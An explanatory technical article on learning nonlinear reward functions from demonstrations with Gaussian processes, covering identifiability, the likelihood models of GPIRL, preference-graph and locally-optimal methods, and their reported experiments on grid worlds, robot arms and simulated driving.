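# Learning nonlinear reward functions from demonstrations with Gaussian processes

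## What is being learned, and what a Gaussian process adds

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which gives every situation a number for how good it is, and an algorithm looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write that function. A driver who balances speed against safety and the law would struggle to say how many minutes saved are worth one near miss, but can still demonstrate competent driving. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, proposed algorithms for recovering the reward from such behaviour, both to teach a skill by example and to find out what a natural system is optimising.

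One family of methods, dating from 2011, models the unknown reward as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. This is useful because the demonstrated behaviour alone determines little about the reward.

### The decision problem and its inverse

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a discount factor and a reward function. On a simulated highway, a state might record the car's lane, its speed and the positions of other vehicles, and the actions would be changing lane, speeding up, slowing down or keeping the same lane and speed. The transition probability $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action, not on how the car got there. The reward $r(s)$ is the number received for being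 in state $s$. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and below 1, gives later rewards less weight. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as the same reward now.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, and its value from a state is the expected discounted total of the rewards that follow:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s, \pi\right]$$

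An optimal policy maximizes this total from every state. In each state it takes an action with the highest $Q(s,a) = r(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$, which is the reward in the current state plus the discounted expected value of the next one. An optimal driver may therefore move into a slow lane, where the reward is low, to reach a high-reward exit.

In the inverse problem, the reward is unknown. The learner has the states, actions, transitions and discount factor, and a set of demonstrations, which are recorded paths of states and the actions taken in them. It looks for a reward that explains those paths.

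Far too many rewards are consistent with the demonstrations. If every state has the same reward, such as zero, every policy is optimal, including the demonstrated one. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes this trivial case from two other causes of ambiguity. The first is the choice of units. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it changes no decision in any environment, so state rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 create the same incentives as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The second is missing evidence. Two rewards can make the same actions optimal in the observed environment but lead to different behaviour elsewhere. For example, footage of a driver only on single-lane roads doesn't show which lane the driver prefers.

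For a demonstrator who always acts optimally, Ng and Russell worked out exactly which state rewards are acceptable. In the form that Amin and Singh give, the condition is a set of linear inequalities, one block for each action $a$:

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} r \ge 0$$

Here $r$ is the vector of state rewards, $P_\pi$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under the demonstrated policy, and $P_a$ is the same matrix for an agent that always takes action $a$. The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} r$ is the vector of state values under $\pi$, so each row requires the expected value of the next state to be at least as high under the demonstrated action as under $a$. The condition holds for $r = 0$ because both sides of every inequality are then zero.

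A demonstrator who sometimes takes second-best actions reveals more about the reward than one who always takes the best action, because the action frequencies show how much better the best action is. But *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that even complete knowledge of such a policy leaves one number per state undetermined. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward that may depend on both has $nk$ entries. The action probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, leaving $n$ undetermined. For example, a 32-by-32 grid with five actions has 5,120 reward entries but only 4,096 independent probabilities.

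The undetermined numbers are the state values. For any values $v$ that one cares to pick, exactly one reward produces both those values and the observed policy:

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

where $\lambda$ sets how readily the demonstrator strays from the best action. Changing $v$ changes the reward without changing the behaviour, because the added terms cancel from one step of a path to the next and leave only a quantity attached to the starting state, which no action can alter. The name for such a change is potential shaping. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite tables to general state and action spaces. In a fixed environment the reward is still identifiable only up to potential shaping, plus arbitrary changes wherever the optimal policy has no chance of going.

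Two rewards that predict the same behaviour on one road may predict different behaviour on another, so the ambiguity matters for predicting what the demonstrator would do elsewhere, though not for copying the demonstrator in the same place. Cao and colleagues show that observing the same demonstrator in two sufficiently different environments, or under two discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant. They also give conditions under which an observer can recover a reward that depends on the state alone. But these results assume that the observer knows the complete policy, meaning every action probability in every state, and a handful of recorded paths provides far less information. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), the common response has been to add assumptions until the data single out one reward.

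### Features, and where a weighted sum fails

Nearly every method assumes that the reward depends on features, measured properties of a state such as the speed of the car or the distance to the nearest police vehicle. The alternative is a table that lists a separate reward for each state. A table can match almost any behaviour, but Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, point out that a reward fitted this way is unlikely to have meaningful structure and does not carry over to new states. A reward based on features can be applied to a new road because speeds and distances can still be measured there.

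The simplest way to use features is to give each a weight and add them up:

$$r(s) = w_1 f_1(s) + w_2 f_2(s) + \dots + w_d f_d(s)$$

Abbeel and Ng (2004) made this assumption in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using driving as an example of a task whose trade-offs are hard to write down. The assumption is useful because there are only $d$ numbers to learn, they are easy to interpret, and the value of a policy is also a weighted sum of the discounted feature totals it collects.

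It also rules out some ordinary preferences. Suppose driving fast is worth 1, driving slowly 0, and driving fast near the police −1. The reward has a constant term and two features, one that is 1 when the car is fast and one that is 1 when police are near. The first three rows of the table below force the constant to be 0, the weight on "fast" to be 1 and the weight on "police near" to be 0. The fourth row should be −1, but these weights give 1.

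| Speed | Police near | Intended reward | Closest linear reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | No | 0 | 0.5 |
| Fast | No | 1 | 0.5 |
| Slow | Yes | 0 | −0.5 |
| Fast | Yes | −1 | −0.5 |

The last column holds the least-squares compromise, which gives speed a weight of zero and police a weight of −1. An agent with this reward would not care how fast it drove and would avoid police cars even when driving slowly. Rescaling or shifting the rewards does not fix this. If the choice of speed has no effect on whether police are near, no single weight on "fast" can explain a driver who speeds up on the open road and slows down near a patrol car, because speeding up implies a positive weight and slowing down implies a negative one.

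A modeller who anticipates the problem can fix it by adding a third feature, "fast and police near", with weight −2. This is easy with two indicators, but twenty indicators give 190 pairs to consider, and with continuous measurements such as distance, someone must also decide how near counts as near. The highway task that Levine and colleagues used to test their method also has a reward that depends on speed and distance to police in combination. The driver should go as fast as possible but avoid exceeding double the speed of traffic within two car-lengths of a police vehicle. They chose the task to be hard for linear methods, and they concede that a linear method should do about as well as theirs where good features for a linear reward are already known.

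### A probability distribution over functions

With a Gaussian process, the reward still depends on a state's features but is no longer assumed to be a weighted sum of them. For example, we can describe the unknown reward of one state by a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward of a second state with nearly the same features has the same distribution. Because the two rewards should be similar, we give them a joint Gaussian distribution with a correlation of, say, 0.9. If the first reward turns out to be 1, the best estimate of the second moves from 0 to 0.9, and its variance falls from 1 to $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$.

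The general case has the same logic with more states. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, give the standard treatment, and their chapter *Regression* defines a Gaussian process as a collection of random variables of which any finite number are jointly Gaussian. Here there is one variable, the reward, for each possible setting of the features. A mean function and a kernel specify the whole process. The mean is usually zero, which costs little in this setting because adding a constant to a reward changes no behaviour. The kernel $k(x, x')$ is the covariance between the rewards at feature vectors $x$ and $x'$, and says how strongly the two should agree. A common choice is the squared exponential:

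$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\lvert x - x' \rvert^2\right)$$

Under this kernel, the rewards of two states have a correlation of 0.88 when the states are half a unit apart, 0.61 at one unit, and 0.14 at two. At three units, the rewards are nearly independent. The size of a unit is adjustable, and automatic relevance determination learns a separate size for each feature.

Suppose the rewards at some points are known exactly. Let $u$ be the vector of those rewards, $K$ the matrix of kernel values between every pair of known points, and $k_*$ the vector of kernel values between a new point $x_*$ and the known ones. The reward at the new point is then Gaussian, with

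$$\text{mean} = k_*^\top K^{-1} u, \qquad \text{variance} = k(x_*, x_*) - k_*^\top K^{-1} k_*$$

The mean is a weighted sum of the known rewards, with nearby points generally getting more weight. The factor $K^{-1}$ corrects for known points that are similar and so repeat the same information. The variance is the prior variance minus an amount that depends on where the known points lie, but not on their rewards.

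For a worked case, let the only feature be the distance to the nearest police car, in units of ten metres, and consider fast driving only. Say the reward is −1 at distance 0 and +1 at distance 2, and the aim is to predict it at distance 1.5. The kernel value between the two known points is $e^{-2} = 0.135$. Between the new point and the known ones the values are $e^{-1.125} = 0.325$ and $e^{-0.125} = 0.882$. So

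$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.135 \\ 0.135 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad u = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad K^{-1}u = \begin{pmatrix} -1.157 \\ 1.157 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the mean is $1.157 \times (0.882 - 0.325) = 0.65$. The variance is $1 - 0.82 = 0.18$, a standard deviation of 0.42. The estimate leans towards the nearer point, as it should, and the error bar is well under half of what it was before. At distance 5 the same calculation gives a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 1.00, so two observations near the police car have taught the model essentially nothing about the road fifty metres away. The textbook chapter *Gaussian Processes* describes the same pattern in general: far from the data, the belief remains what it was at the start.

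A Gaussian process can fit all four highway cases. Its mean equals the known reward at each known point, so conditioning on the four cases reproduces 0, 1, 0 and −1. It can also represent a linear reward, since Rasmussen and Williams show that a weighted sum with Gaussian weights is a Gaussian process with a particular kernel, while the squared exponential kernel amounts to a weighted sum of infinitely many features.

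A model that can represent a preference may still fail to predict it from other cases. With the fourth case removed, the same Gaussian process, using the two 0-or-1 indicators, predicts a reward of 0.61 for fast driving near the police, with a standard deviation of 0.63. The true reward of −1 is about two and a half standard deviations below that estimate. A linear reward fitted to the same three cases predicts exactly 1. The Gaussian process is closer and provides a measure of uncertainty, but it needs evidence about fast driving near the police to get the sign right.

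### Rewards that nobody observes

The calculations above assumed that the rewards at some points were known. Ordinary Gaussian-process regression assumes nearly the same thing, because its data are values of the function itself, usually with some noise. If the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, the formulas change only in that $K + \sigma^2 I$ replaces $K$ and the noisy values replace $u$. For example, Rasmussen and Williams model a robot arm using 44,484 training examples that pair the arm's positions, velocities and accelerations with a measured torque. A recording of a drive shows where the car was and what the driver did, but it contains no measurements of the reward. The reward is latent, meaning that it affects the data but is never observed.

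The link from rewards to actions is also indirect. A driver chooses an action for its $Q$ value, which depends on the rewards of every state the action might lead to, so speeding up may reflect a liking for speed or an exit two kilometres ahead. No closed formula turns a set of actions into a posterior over rewards. Levine and colleagues instead treat the rewards at a chosen set of points as unknowns, and search for the values and kernel settings that make the demonstrated actions probable while remaining plausible under the Gaussian process. The conditional mean of the Gaussian process then gives the reward everywhere else.

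A reward of zero everywhere satisfies Ng and Russell's inequalities, and the zero-mean prior makes this old problem worse by giving that reward the highest probability density. A method that required only that the demonstrated actions be no worse than the alternatives could therefore return zero. A soft policy, which makes better actions exponentially more likely, makes zero a poor explanation of the demonstrator's choices. With zero reward, a demonstrator would choose among five actions with equal probability, and any particular run of 20 choices would have a chance of about one in 95 trillion. A reward that favours the choices actually made can fit far better.

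Two groups published Gaussian-process rewards in 2011. *Inverse reinforcement learning with Gaussian process* (Qiao and Beling, 2011), from the middle of that year, presents a method based on preference graphs, which record the actions a demonstrator ranks above others. Later that year, Levine and colleagues published GPIRL, which combines the Gaussian process with a soft policy, at the NIPS machine-learning conference. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (Jin, Damianou and colleagues, 2017) presents a layered version, in which the output of one Gaussian process feeds another. A first draft appeared in December 2015, and the finished paper was published at the 2017 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence.

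## Choosing a model of how the demonstrator acts

A Gaussian process describes which rewards are plausible. Connecting those rewards to actions requires a likelihood, a formula for how probable the demonstrated actions are under a given reward. The likelihood depends on an assumption about how the demonstrator chooses actions. GPIRL assumes that the demonstrator usually takes good actions and sometimes takes worse ones. Qiao and Beling first assume that the demonstrator always takes the best action, then allow some noise. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) assumes that no small change would improve the demonstrator's path, though a quite different path might be better.

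Under all three assumptions, only the actions give evidence about the reward. The chance that a police car appears on the next stretch of road does not depend on what the driver wants, so it cancels when we compare two candidate rewards. Qiao and Beling point out that recording a drive therefore gives the same information as asking the driver what they would do in each of the same states.

### The soft policy

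GPIRL takes its demonstrator from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. Three equations define the soft policy:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

$$V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a), \qquad P(a \mid s) = \exp\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)$$

The first equation has the same form as before. In the second, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials replaces the largest $Q$ value. Suppose a state has two actions with $Q$ values of 2 and 1. Then $V = \log(e^2 + e^1) = 2.31$, a little above the larger of the two, and the probabilities are $e^{2 - 2.31} = 0.73$ for the better action and $e^{1 - 2.31} = 0.27$ for the worse one. The probabilities depend only on the gap between the $Q$ values, so values of 102 and 101 would give the same result. A gap of 3 would give 0.95 and 0.05. The demonstrator therefore almost always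 picks the best action when the others are much worse, and chooses almost at random when the actions are about equally good.

The log likelihood of the demonstrations adds up one term for each action taken:

$$\log P(D \mid r) = \sum_i \sum_t \big( Q(s_{i,t}, a_{i,t}) - V(s_{i,t}) \big)$$

where $i$ runs over the demonstrated paths and $t$ over the steps of each. In the two-action state, the better action contributes −0.31 and the worse one −1.31. If the demonstrator passes through that state four times and takes the better action three times, the total is −2.25. Under a reward that made the two actions equal, the same four choices would total −2.77, and under one that put the gap at 3 they would total −3.19. The best-fitting gap is log 3, or about 1.10, which reproduces the observed frequencies exactly.

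The demonstrations determine the scale of the reward as well as its shape. GPIRL needs no separate setting for how careful the demonstrator is, because it infers smaller differences in reward from careless demonstrations.

A second form of the model will matter for continuous problems. Suppose actions have deterministic results, there is no discounting, and the path has a fixed length. Then the log probability of an action, $Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)$, equals $r(s_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. When we add this up along the path, the intermediate values cancel, so the log probability of the path is its total reward minus $V(s_0)$, the soft value of the starting state. A path's probability is thus proportional to the exponential of its total reward, and $\exp V(s_0)$ is the sum of that exponential over every path the demonstrator could have taken.

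The soft policy favours states with many acceptable options. Suppose one road leads to a junction with five onward routes, each worth 0, and a second road leads to a single route worth 1. Ignoring discounting, the second road is better. But the soft value of the junction is log 5 ≈ 1.61, against 1 for the single route, so the soft policy takes the first road 65% of the time. The Boltzmann-rational model, a close relative, avoids this by making the probability of an action proportional to $\exp(\beta Q^*(s,a))$, where $Q^*$ is the ordinary optimal value, computed with a maximum, and $\beta$ sets how consistently the demonstrator chooses higher-value actions. With $\beta = 1$, this demonstrator would take the second road 73% of the time.

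The main drawback of the soft policy is the amount of computation it needs. $V$ and $Q$ depend on each other, so there is no direct formula for either. An algorithm has to start from a guess and apply the equations to every state repeatedly until the values settle, and it has to do this for each new reward it tries. With a discount factor of 0.9, each sweep through the states shrinks the remaining error by at least a tenth, so a hundred sweeps reduce it to less than 0.003% of its original size. On a 32-by-32 grid with five actions, a hundred sweeps take 512,000 updates of individual $Q$ values, and an optimiser that tries 200 rewards needs about 100 million. A modern computer can do this easily, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe a state. A car described by eight quantities, with ten levels each, has 100 million states.

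Some current methods still require this much computation. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026), for example, describes a method for demonstrators with differing goals, which runs 100 sweeps for every reward it evaluates. Other methods work in the opposite direction, from $Q$ values to the reward. If the optimal $Q$ values are known, the reward follows in a single step, as $Q^*(s,a)$ minus the discounted expected value of the best next action. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) use this in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They learn a probability distribution over the $Q$ values and derive the distribution over rewards from it. In continuous problems, the distribution over $Q$ values is a Gaussian process with a neural network supplying its inputs. They use the Boltzmann-rational likelihood, and they have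 trained the method on raw pixels from two Atari games, which no earlier Bayesian method had achieved. The drawback is that the kernel now describes which actions have similar long-run values, so it no longer shows directly which features the reward depends on.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) takes a related approach under the maximum-entropy model itself. It estimates the demonstrator's action probabilities with an ordinary classifier, fixes by convention the numbers that behaviour does not determine, and then recovers $Q$ values and rewards by regression.

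### Linear constraints and preference graphs

Qiao and Beling avoid the repeated solving by computing values from the demonstrated policy. Their first method requires that the observer has seen the demonstrator's action in every state and that all those actions are optimal. The likelihood of a reward is then 1 if it makes all the demonstrated actions optimal and 0 otherwise. The rewards with likelihood 1 are exactly those that satisfy Ng and Russell's linear inequalities.

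The inequalities leave a large region of acceptable rewards, and a Gaussian prior picks one point from it. If the prior on the vector of state rewards has mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the most probable acceptable reward solves

$$\min_r \ \tfrac{1}{2}(r-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(r-\mu)$$

subject to the inequalities in their strict form, with "greater than" in place of "at least", and to an upper and a lower limit on each reward. This is a convex quadratic program. The quantity to minimise is bowl-shaped and the constraints have flat sides, so there are no false minima for a solver to get stuck in. The observed policy fixes the coefficients of the inequalities, which the solver computes only once. A 30-by-30 grid with five actions has 900 unknown rewards and 3,600 constraints, well within the reach of standard software.

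A two-state example shows how much the data contribute. Suppose the demonstrator can move to either state at every step and always moves to state 2. The constraint then reduces to $r_2 > r_1$, whatever the discount factor. If the prior mean is 0 for state 1 and 1 for state 2, it already satisfies the constraint, so the observation changes nothing. If these means are swapped and the variances are equal and independent, the solution moves to the edge of the permitted region, where both rewards are 0.5, because the solver stops as soon as the demonstrated action is barely better than the alternative. A prior mean of zero for both states again gives a reward close to zero everywhere. In this method, the demonstrations only rule out rewards, and the size of the differences between rewards comes from the prior. The modeller therefore needs either an informative prior mean or a required margin between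 the best action and the rest.

Observers rarely see an action in every state. Qiao and Beling mention a crude fix, averaging the transition probabilities over all actions wherever the demonstrator's choice is missing, but their main answer is a second method based on preference graphs. For each observed state, a graph places the actions that the demonstrator treats as best in a top layer and the others in a bottom layer. An arrow from each top action to each bottom action marks a strict preference, and a two-way link between any two top actions marks them as equally good. A graph of five actions has four arrows if one action is in the top layer, or six arrows and one link if two are.

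Each arrow contributes a probability that depends on the difference in $Q$ values. Qiao and Beling add independent Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to each side of the comparison, so the difference has noise with variance $2\sigma^2$, and the probability that action $a$ ranks above action $b$ is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. Statisticians call this a probit likelihood. Each two-way link contributes a factor of $\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(Q(s,a) - Q(s,b))^2\right)$, which is largest when the two values are equal.

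For $Q$ values of 2 and 1 with $\sigma = 1$, the probit gives the better action a probability of 0.76, close to the soft policy's 0.73. The two likelihoods differ more on serious mistakes. When the demonstrator takes an action whose $Q$ value is 5 below the alternative, the log likelihood of that choice is −5.0 under the soft policy and −8.5 under the probit. At a gap of 10, the values are −10 and about −28. The soft policy's penalty grows in proportion to the gap and the probit's grows roughly with its square, so a single serious mistake has a larger effect on the preference-graph method. The method also learns $\sigma$ from the data and can reduce this effect by raising $\sigma$, but that weakens the evidence from every other choice too.

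The graph also discards how often the demonstrator chose each action. If a driver passes through the same state ten times, changing lane nine times and staying in lane once, a soft policy fits a gap of log 9, or about 2.2, between the $Q$ values of the two actions. In a two-layer graph with both actions in the top layer, the likelihood favours equal $Q$ values whatever the counts.

Qiao and Beling let the reward depend on the action as well as the state, and give each action its own independent Gaussian process. This is flexible but needs more data. Sixty observed states with five actions give 300 unknown rewards, but one observed action in each state gives only 240 comparisons. Evidence about the reward for accelerating in a state also doesn't directly help estimate the reward for braking there. The computation is still easy because every $Q$ value is linear in the rewards when the observed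 policy is held fixed. The negative log posterior is therefore convex, and Newton's method can find its minimum. Fitting the kernel settings also requires a Laplace approximation. The value calculation covers only the observed states, so rewards further along the road have no influence if the demonstrations never reach them.

Qiao and Beling's first experiment used a grid world where an agent must reach a goal square around obstacles. The agent can stay put or move in one of four directions. A move goes as intended with probability 0.65, goes in some other direction with probability 0.2 and fails with probability 0.15. They compared their two methods with Ng and Russell's linear method. Given the complete policy, all three methods found rewards whose optimal policy was identical to the demonstrated one. The rewards differed in how quickly a reinforcement learner could use them. The table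 gives the average time in seconds over 50 simulations.

| Grid | Linear method | Quadratic program | Preference graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 2.61 | 2.06 | 1.20 |
| 20 × 20 | 20.05 | 15.75 | 9.32 |
| 30 × 30 | 75.12 | 64.30 | 35.11 |

The reward from preference graphs cut the time to find a policy by a little over half on every grid, not counting the time to learn the reward. Qiao and Beling suggest that their rewards give the learner useful feedback on the way to the goal, whereas with a sparser reward it would wander. That would help in practice, but it is not evidence that the rewards are closer to the true one.

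In the harder version of the test, the methods learned from 5 to 100 demonstrated paths. Qiao and Beling then generated 1,000 new grid-world problems with random starting squares, solved them with each learned reward and counted how often the agent reached the teacher's goal. The preference-graph method succeeded more often than the linear method, particularly with few demonstrations, and its results varied less. Reaching the goal is a lenient criterion, though, because a reward that peaks at the right square can lead the agent there even if it is wrong everywhere else.

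The second experiment simulated a car too weak to drive straight out of a U-shaped valley, so it has to back up one slope to gather speed for the other. Qiao and Beling divided the car's position and velocity into either 60 or 120 discrete states and gave the method the teacher's behaviour in only half of them. The Gaussian process predicted the rewards in the other half. Over about 300 episodes, a learner using the predicted reward escaped in roughly as many steps as one using the true reward. This experiment tests the Gaussian process better than the first, because half of the rewards came from the kernel alone, but the problem has only two features, and both matter. Qiao and Beling report no experiment that varied how well the teacher acted, so the noise term in their likelihood remained largely untested.

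*Gaussian processes non‐linear inverse reinforcement learning* (Qiao and Lin, 2021) analyses a Bayesian framework for inverse problems in decision-making and optimisation. Like Qiao's work a decade earlier, it combines a Gaussian process with preference graphs.

### Paths that are only locally best

Both 2011 methods work with a list of states. A robot arm with continuous angles and torques has no such list, and dividing each quantity into intervals soon becomes impractical. An arm with two joints has two angles and two velocities. At 20 intervals each, that is 160,000 states, and a third joint raises the number to 64 million. Levine and Koltun address such problems by considering the reward only close to the demonstrated path.

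They start from the path form of the soft policy. Let $\mathbf{a}$ be the vector of all the actions on a path, and $R(\mathbf{a})$ the total reward that those actions collect from a given starting state. The actions' results are certain and the path has a fixed length, so

$$P(\mathbf{a} \mid s_0) = \frac{e^{R(\mathbf{a})}}{\int e^{R(\tilde{\mathbf{a}})}\, d\tilde{\mathbf{a}}}$$

The integral in the denominator runs over every possible sequence of actions, and computing it exactly would require solving the whole control problem. Levine and Koltun replace $R$ inside the integral by its second-order Taylor expansion around the demonstrated actions:

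$$R(\tilde{\mathbf{a}}) \approx R(\mathbf{a}) + \mathbf{g}^\top(\tilde{\mathbf{a}} - \mathbf{a}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\tilde{\mathbf{a}} - \mathbf{a})^\top \mathbf{H}\,(\tilde{\mathbf{a}} - \mathbf{a})$$

Here $\mathbf{g}$ is the gradient of the total reward, which measures how fast it changes as each action changes, and $\mathbf{H}$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how the reward curves. If the path lies near a peak, the curvature is negative in every direction and the integrand has the shape of a Gaussian, whose integral has a known formula. The factor $e^{R(\mathbf{a})}$ then appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. With $d$ action values in all, what remains is

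$$\log P(\mathbf{a} \mid s_0) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{g}^\top \mathbf{H}^{-1}\mathbf{g} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\lvert -\mathbf{H}\rvert - \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi$$

(The paper's final formula omits the minus sign inside the determinant, though the line before it includes the sign.) The formula no longer depends on the height of the peak. The first term is zero when the path is exactly at a peak and becomes more negative the further away the peak is. The second term is larger for a sharp peak than for a broad one.

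For a single action with a demonstrated value of 0 and a candidate reward that peaks at $m$ with curvature $-h$, the log likelihood is $-\tfrac{1}{2}hm^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log h - 0.92$. A peak at 0.1 with $h = 4$ gives −0.25. Moving that peak to 1 lowers the log likelihood to −2.23, and flattening the original peak to $h = 0.25$ lowers it to −1.61. For a given $m$, the likelihood is highest when $h = 1/m^2$, or, with several demonstrations, when $h$ is one over their average squared distance from the peak. The spread of the demonstrations therefore determines how sharp the learned reward is, much as the frequencies of actions determine its size in GPIRL. With only one, nearly perfect demonstration, the likelihood would be highest for an extremely sharp peak, which the prior has to prevent.

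This explains why the demonstrations need only be locally optimal. Levine and Koltun give the example of a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly on a roundabout route. If that route is worth 5 less in total than the best one, a soft policy choosing between the two would take it with a probability of 0.7%, and would take it on ten drives out of ten with a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-22}$. A method based on the full soft policy would have to distort the reward to make these drives more probable. The local approximation ignores other routes, so it can use the drives to learn how to take a turn but not which route to choose. This loses information when the driver did pick the best route.

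The method uses the gradient and Hessian of the reward along the path, which limits the choice of features. The chain rule gives the gradient by multiplying the change in reward per unit of each feature by the change in that feature as the car moves. The Hessian also requires second derivatives. A feature that is 1 within two car-lengths of a police vehicle and 0 elsewhere has zero derivative on both sides of the boundary and no derivative at it, so the method cannot learn from it. The distance to the vehicle works, as does a smooth bump centred on it. Levine and Koltun note that numerical differences can replace exact derivatives, but features with jumps remain a poor fit.

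An early action also affects every later state, and the derivatives have to account for this. For a path of 100 steps with two controls, $\mathbf{H}$ is a 200-by-200 matrix, and the exact calculation takes time that grows with the cube of the path length. A faster version treats the response of the arm or car to its controls as linear near the path, and takes time proportional to the length. (The paper's project page corrects the indexing of one matrix in this part of the paper.) At the start of the fitting, the current reward may put a demonstration in a valley, which leaves the logarithm undefined. To prevent this, Levine and Koltun add an artificial term that bends the reward downwards in every direction. The term is strong enough at first to turn every valley into a peak, and they gradually remove it.

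They tried this likelihood with two forms of reward, a weighted sum of features and a Gaussian process of the kind used in GPIRL. They compared these with the original maximum-entropy method, run on a discretised version of each problem, and with OptV, an algorithm by Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and Emanuel Todorov that learns values instead of rewards. They measured how much true reward was lost by following the best path under the learned reward, from 32 starting states that were not in the training data.

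Levine and Koltun tested their method on a simple task of moving across a plane, using examples that were either globally optimal or only locally optimal, and repeated each test eight times. Both forms of the method, one using a weighted sum of features and the other a Gaussian process, converged on the right behaviour with either kind of example. The maximum-entropy method did not converge with locally optimal examples, however many it received. The weighted sum needed fewer examples than the Gaussian process because its features included 25 smooth bumps spread over the plane, which could reproduce the true reward almost directly.

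The robot-arm test removed that advantage. The true reward had a peak in the middle of the arm's workspace with four pits around it, and a penalty for large torques. With two links and the same 25 bumps as features, the weighted sum could still represent the reward. Levine and Koltun then supplied only the horizontal and vertical position of the arm's tip. A weighted sum of two coordinates cannot have a peak in the middle, and only the Gaussian-process version learned the reward. When they added links to the arm, its computation time grew moderately and the quality of the learned reward fell only slightly. OptV's computation time grew exponentially, and the maximum-entropy method was impractical beyond two links.

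The last test used human drivers in a simulator with continuous control of the accelerator, brakes and steering. The Gaussian-process version learned from sixteen 13-second examples of an aggressive driver who cut other cars off, an evasive driver who drove fast but kept clear of them, and a tailgater. The features were speed, distance from the lane centre and smooth bumps around the other cars. The true reward is unknown, so Levine and Koltun compared the learned behaviour with held-out human drives that started from the same states. "Behind" and "in front" are the time spent within two car-lengths behind or in front of another car.

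| Style | Driver | Average speed (km/h) | Seconds behind | Seconds in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Learned | 158.1 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| | Human | 158.2 | 3.5 | 16.7 |
| Evasive | Learned | 150.1 | 7.2 | 3.7 |
| | Human | 149.5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| Tailgater | Learned | 97.5 | 111.0 | 0.0 |
| | Human | 115.3 | 99.5 | 7.0 |

The three styles are easy to tell apart in the learned behaviour, and two of them match the human's speed very closely. The learned tailgater exaggerates the style. It drives 18 km/h slower than the human and is never in front of another car, plausibly because the human sometimes overtook for reasons that the features do not capture. These statistics also describe behaviour on the same kind of road, which several different rewards could produce.

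### Matching the model to the demonstrator

The soft policy is the natural choice when the problem has a manageable number of states and known transition probabilities, and the demonstrations are ordinary human ones, because it uses the frequency of each action and tolerates mistakes. The quadratic program suits a complete policy from an optimal source, such as a planning program. Preference graphs make most sense when the data are comparisons, such as an expert's marks showing which actions are acceptable in each state. The local approximation suits continuous control with smooth features, unless outcomes depend heavily on chance, because Levine and Koltun's derivation covers only deterministic dynamics.

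A demonstrator who performs worse than the model assumes does the most damage when the model assumes strict optimality, because every mistake then becomes a constraint that the reward has to satisfy. Levine and colleagues saw this in FIRL, their earlier method, which builds its own features and assumes optimal behaviour. Given noisy examples, it learned an overcomplicated reward under which the mistakes would have been optimal. In the quadratic program, mistakes that contradict one another can also rule out every reward except a constant one.

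*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) formally analyses which errors in the assumed behaviour still lead to an equivalent reward, given unlimited data. The optimality model tolerates no such errors. The soft policy tolerates a wrong assumption about how random the demonstrator is, but no other error if the learned reward has to rank all policies correctly. This fits the earlier point about size, since a noisier demonstrator yields a smaller reward with the same ranking. The Boltzmann-rational model tolerates more errors when only the optimal policy has to be right, because it recovers that policy from any demonstrator who takes every action at least occasionally and the best actions most often.

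Even mistaking one of these two noisy demonstrators for the other is enough to cause an error. In the junction example, a Boltzmann-rational driver takes the single road, worth 1, 73% of the time. An observer who assumes a soft policy, and knows that the five ways on from the junction are worth 0, concludes that the single road is worth 2.61, because a driver following a soft policy would need a larger reward to pass up so many options that often.

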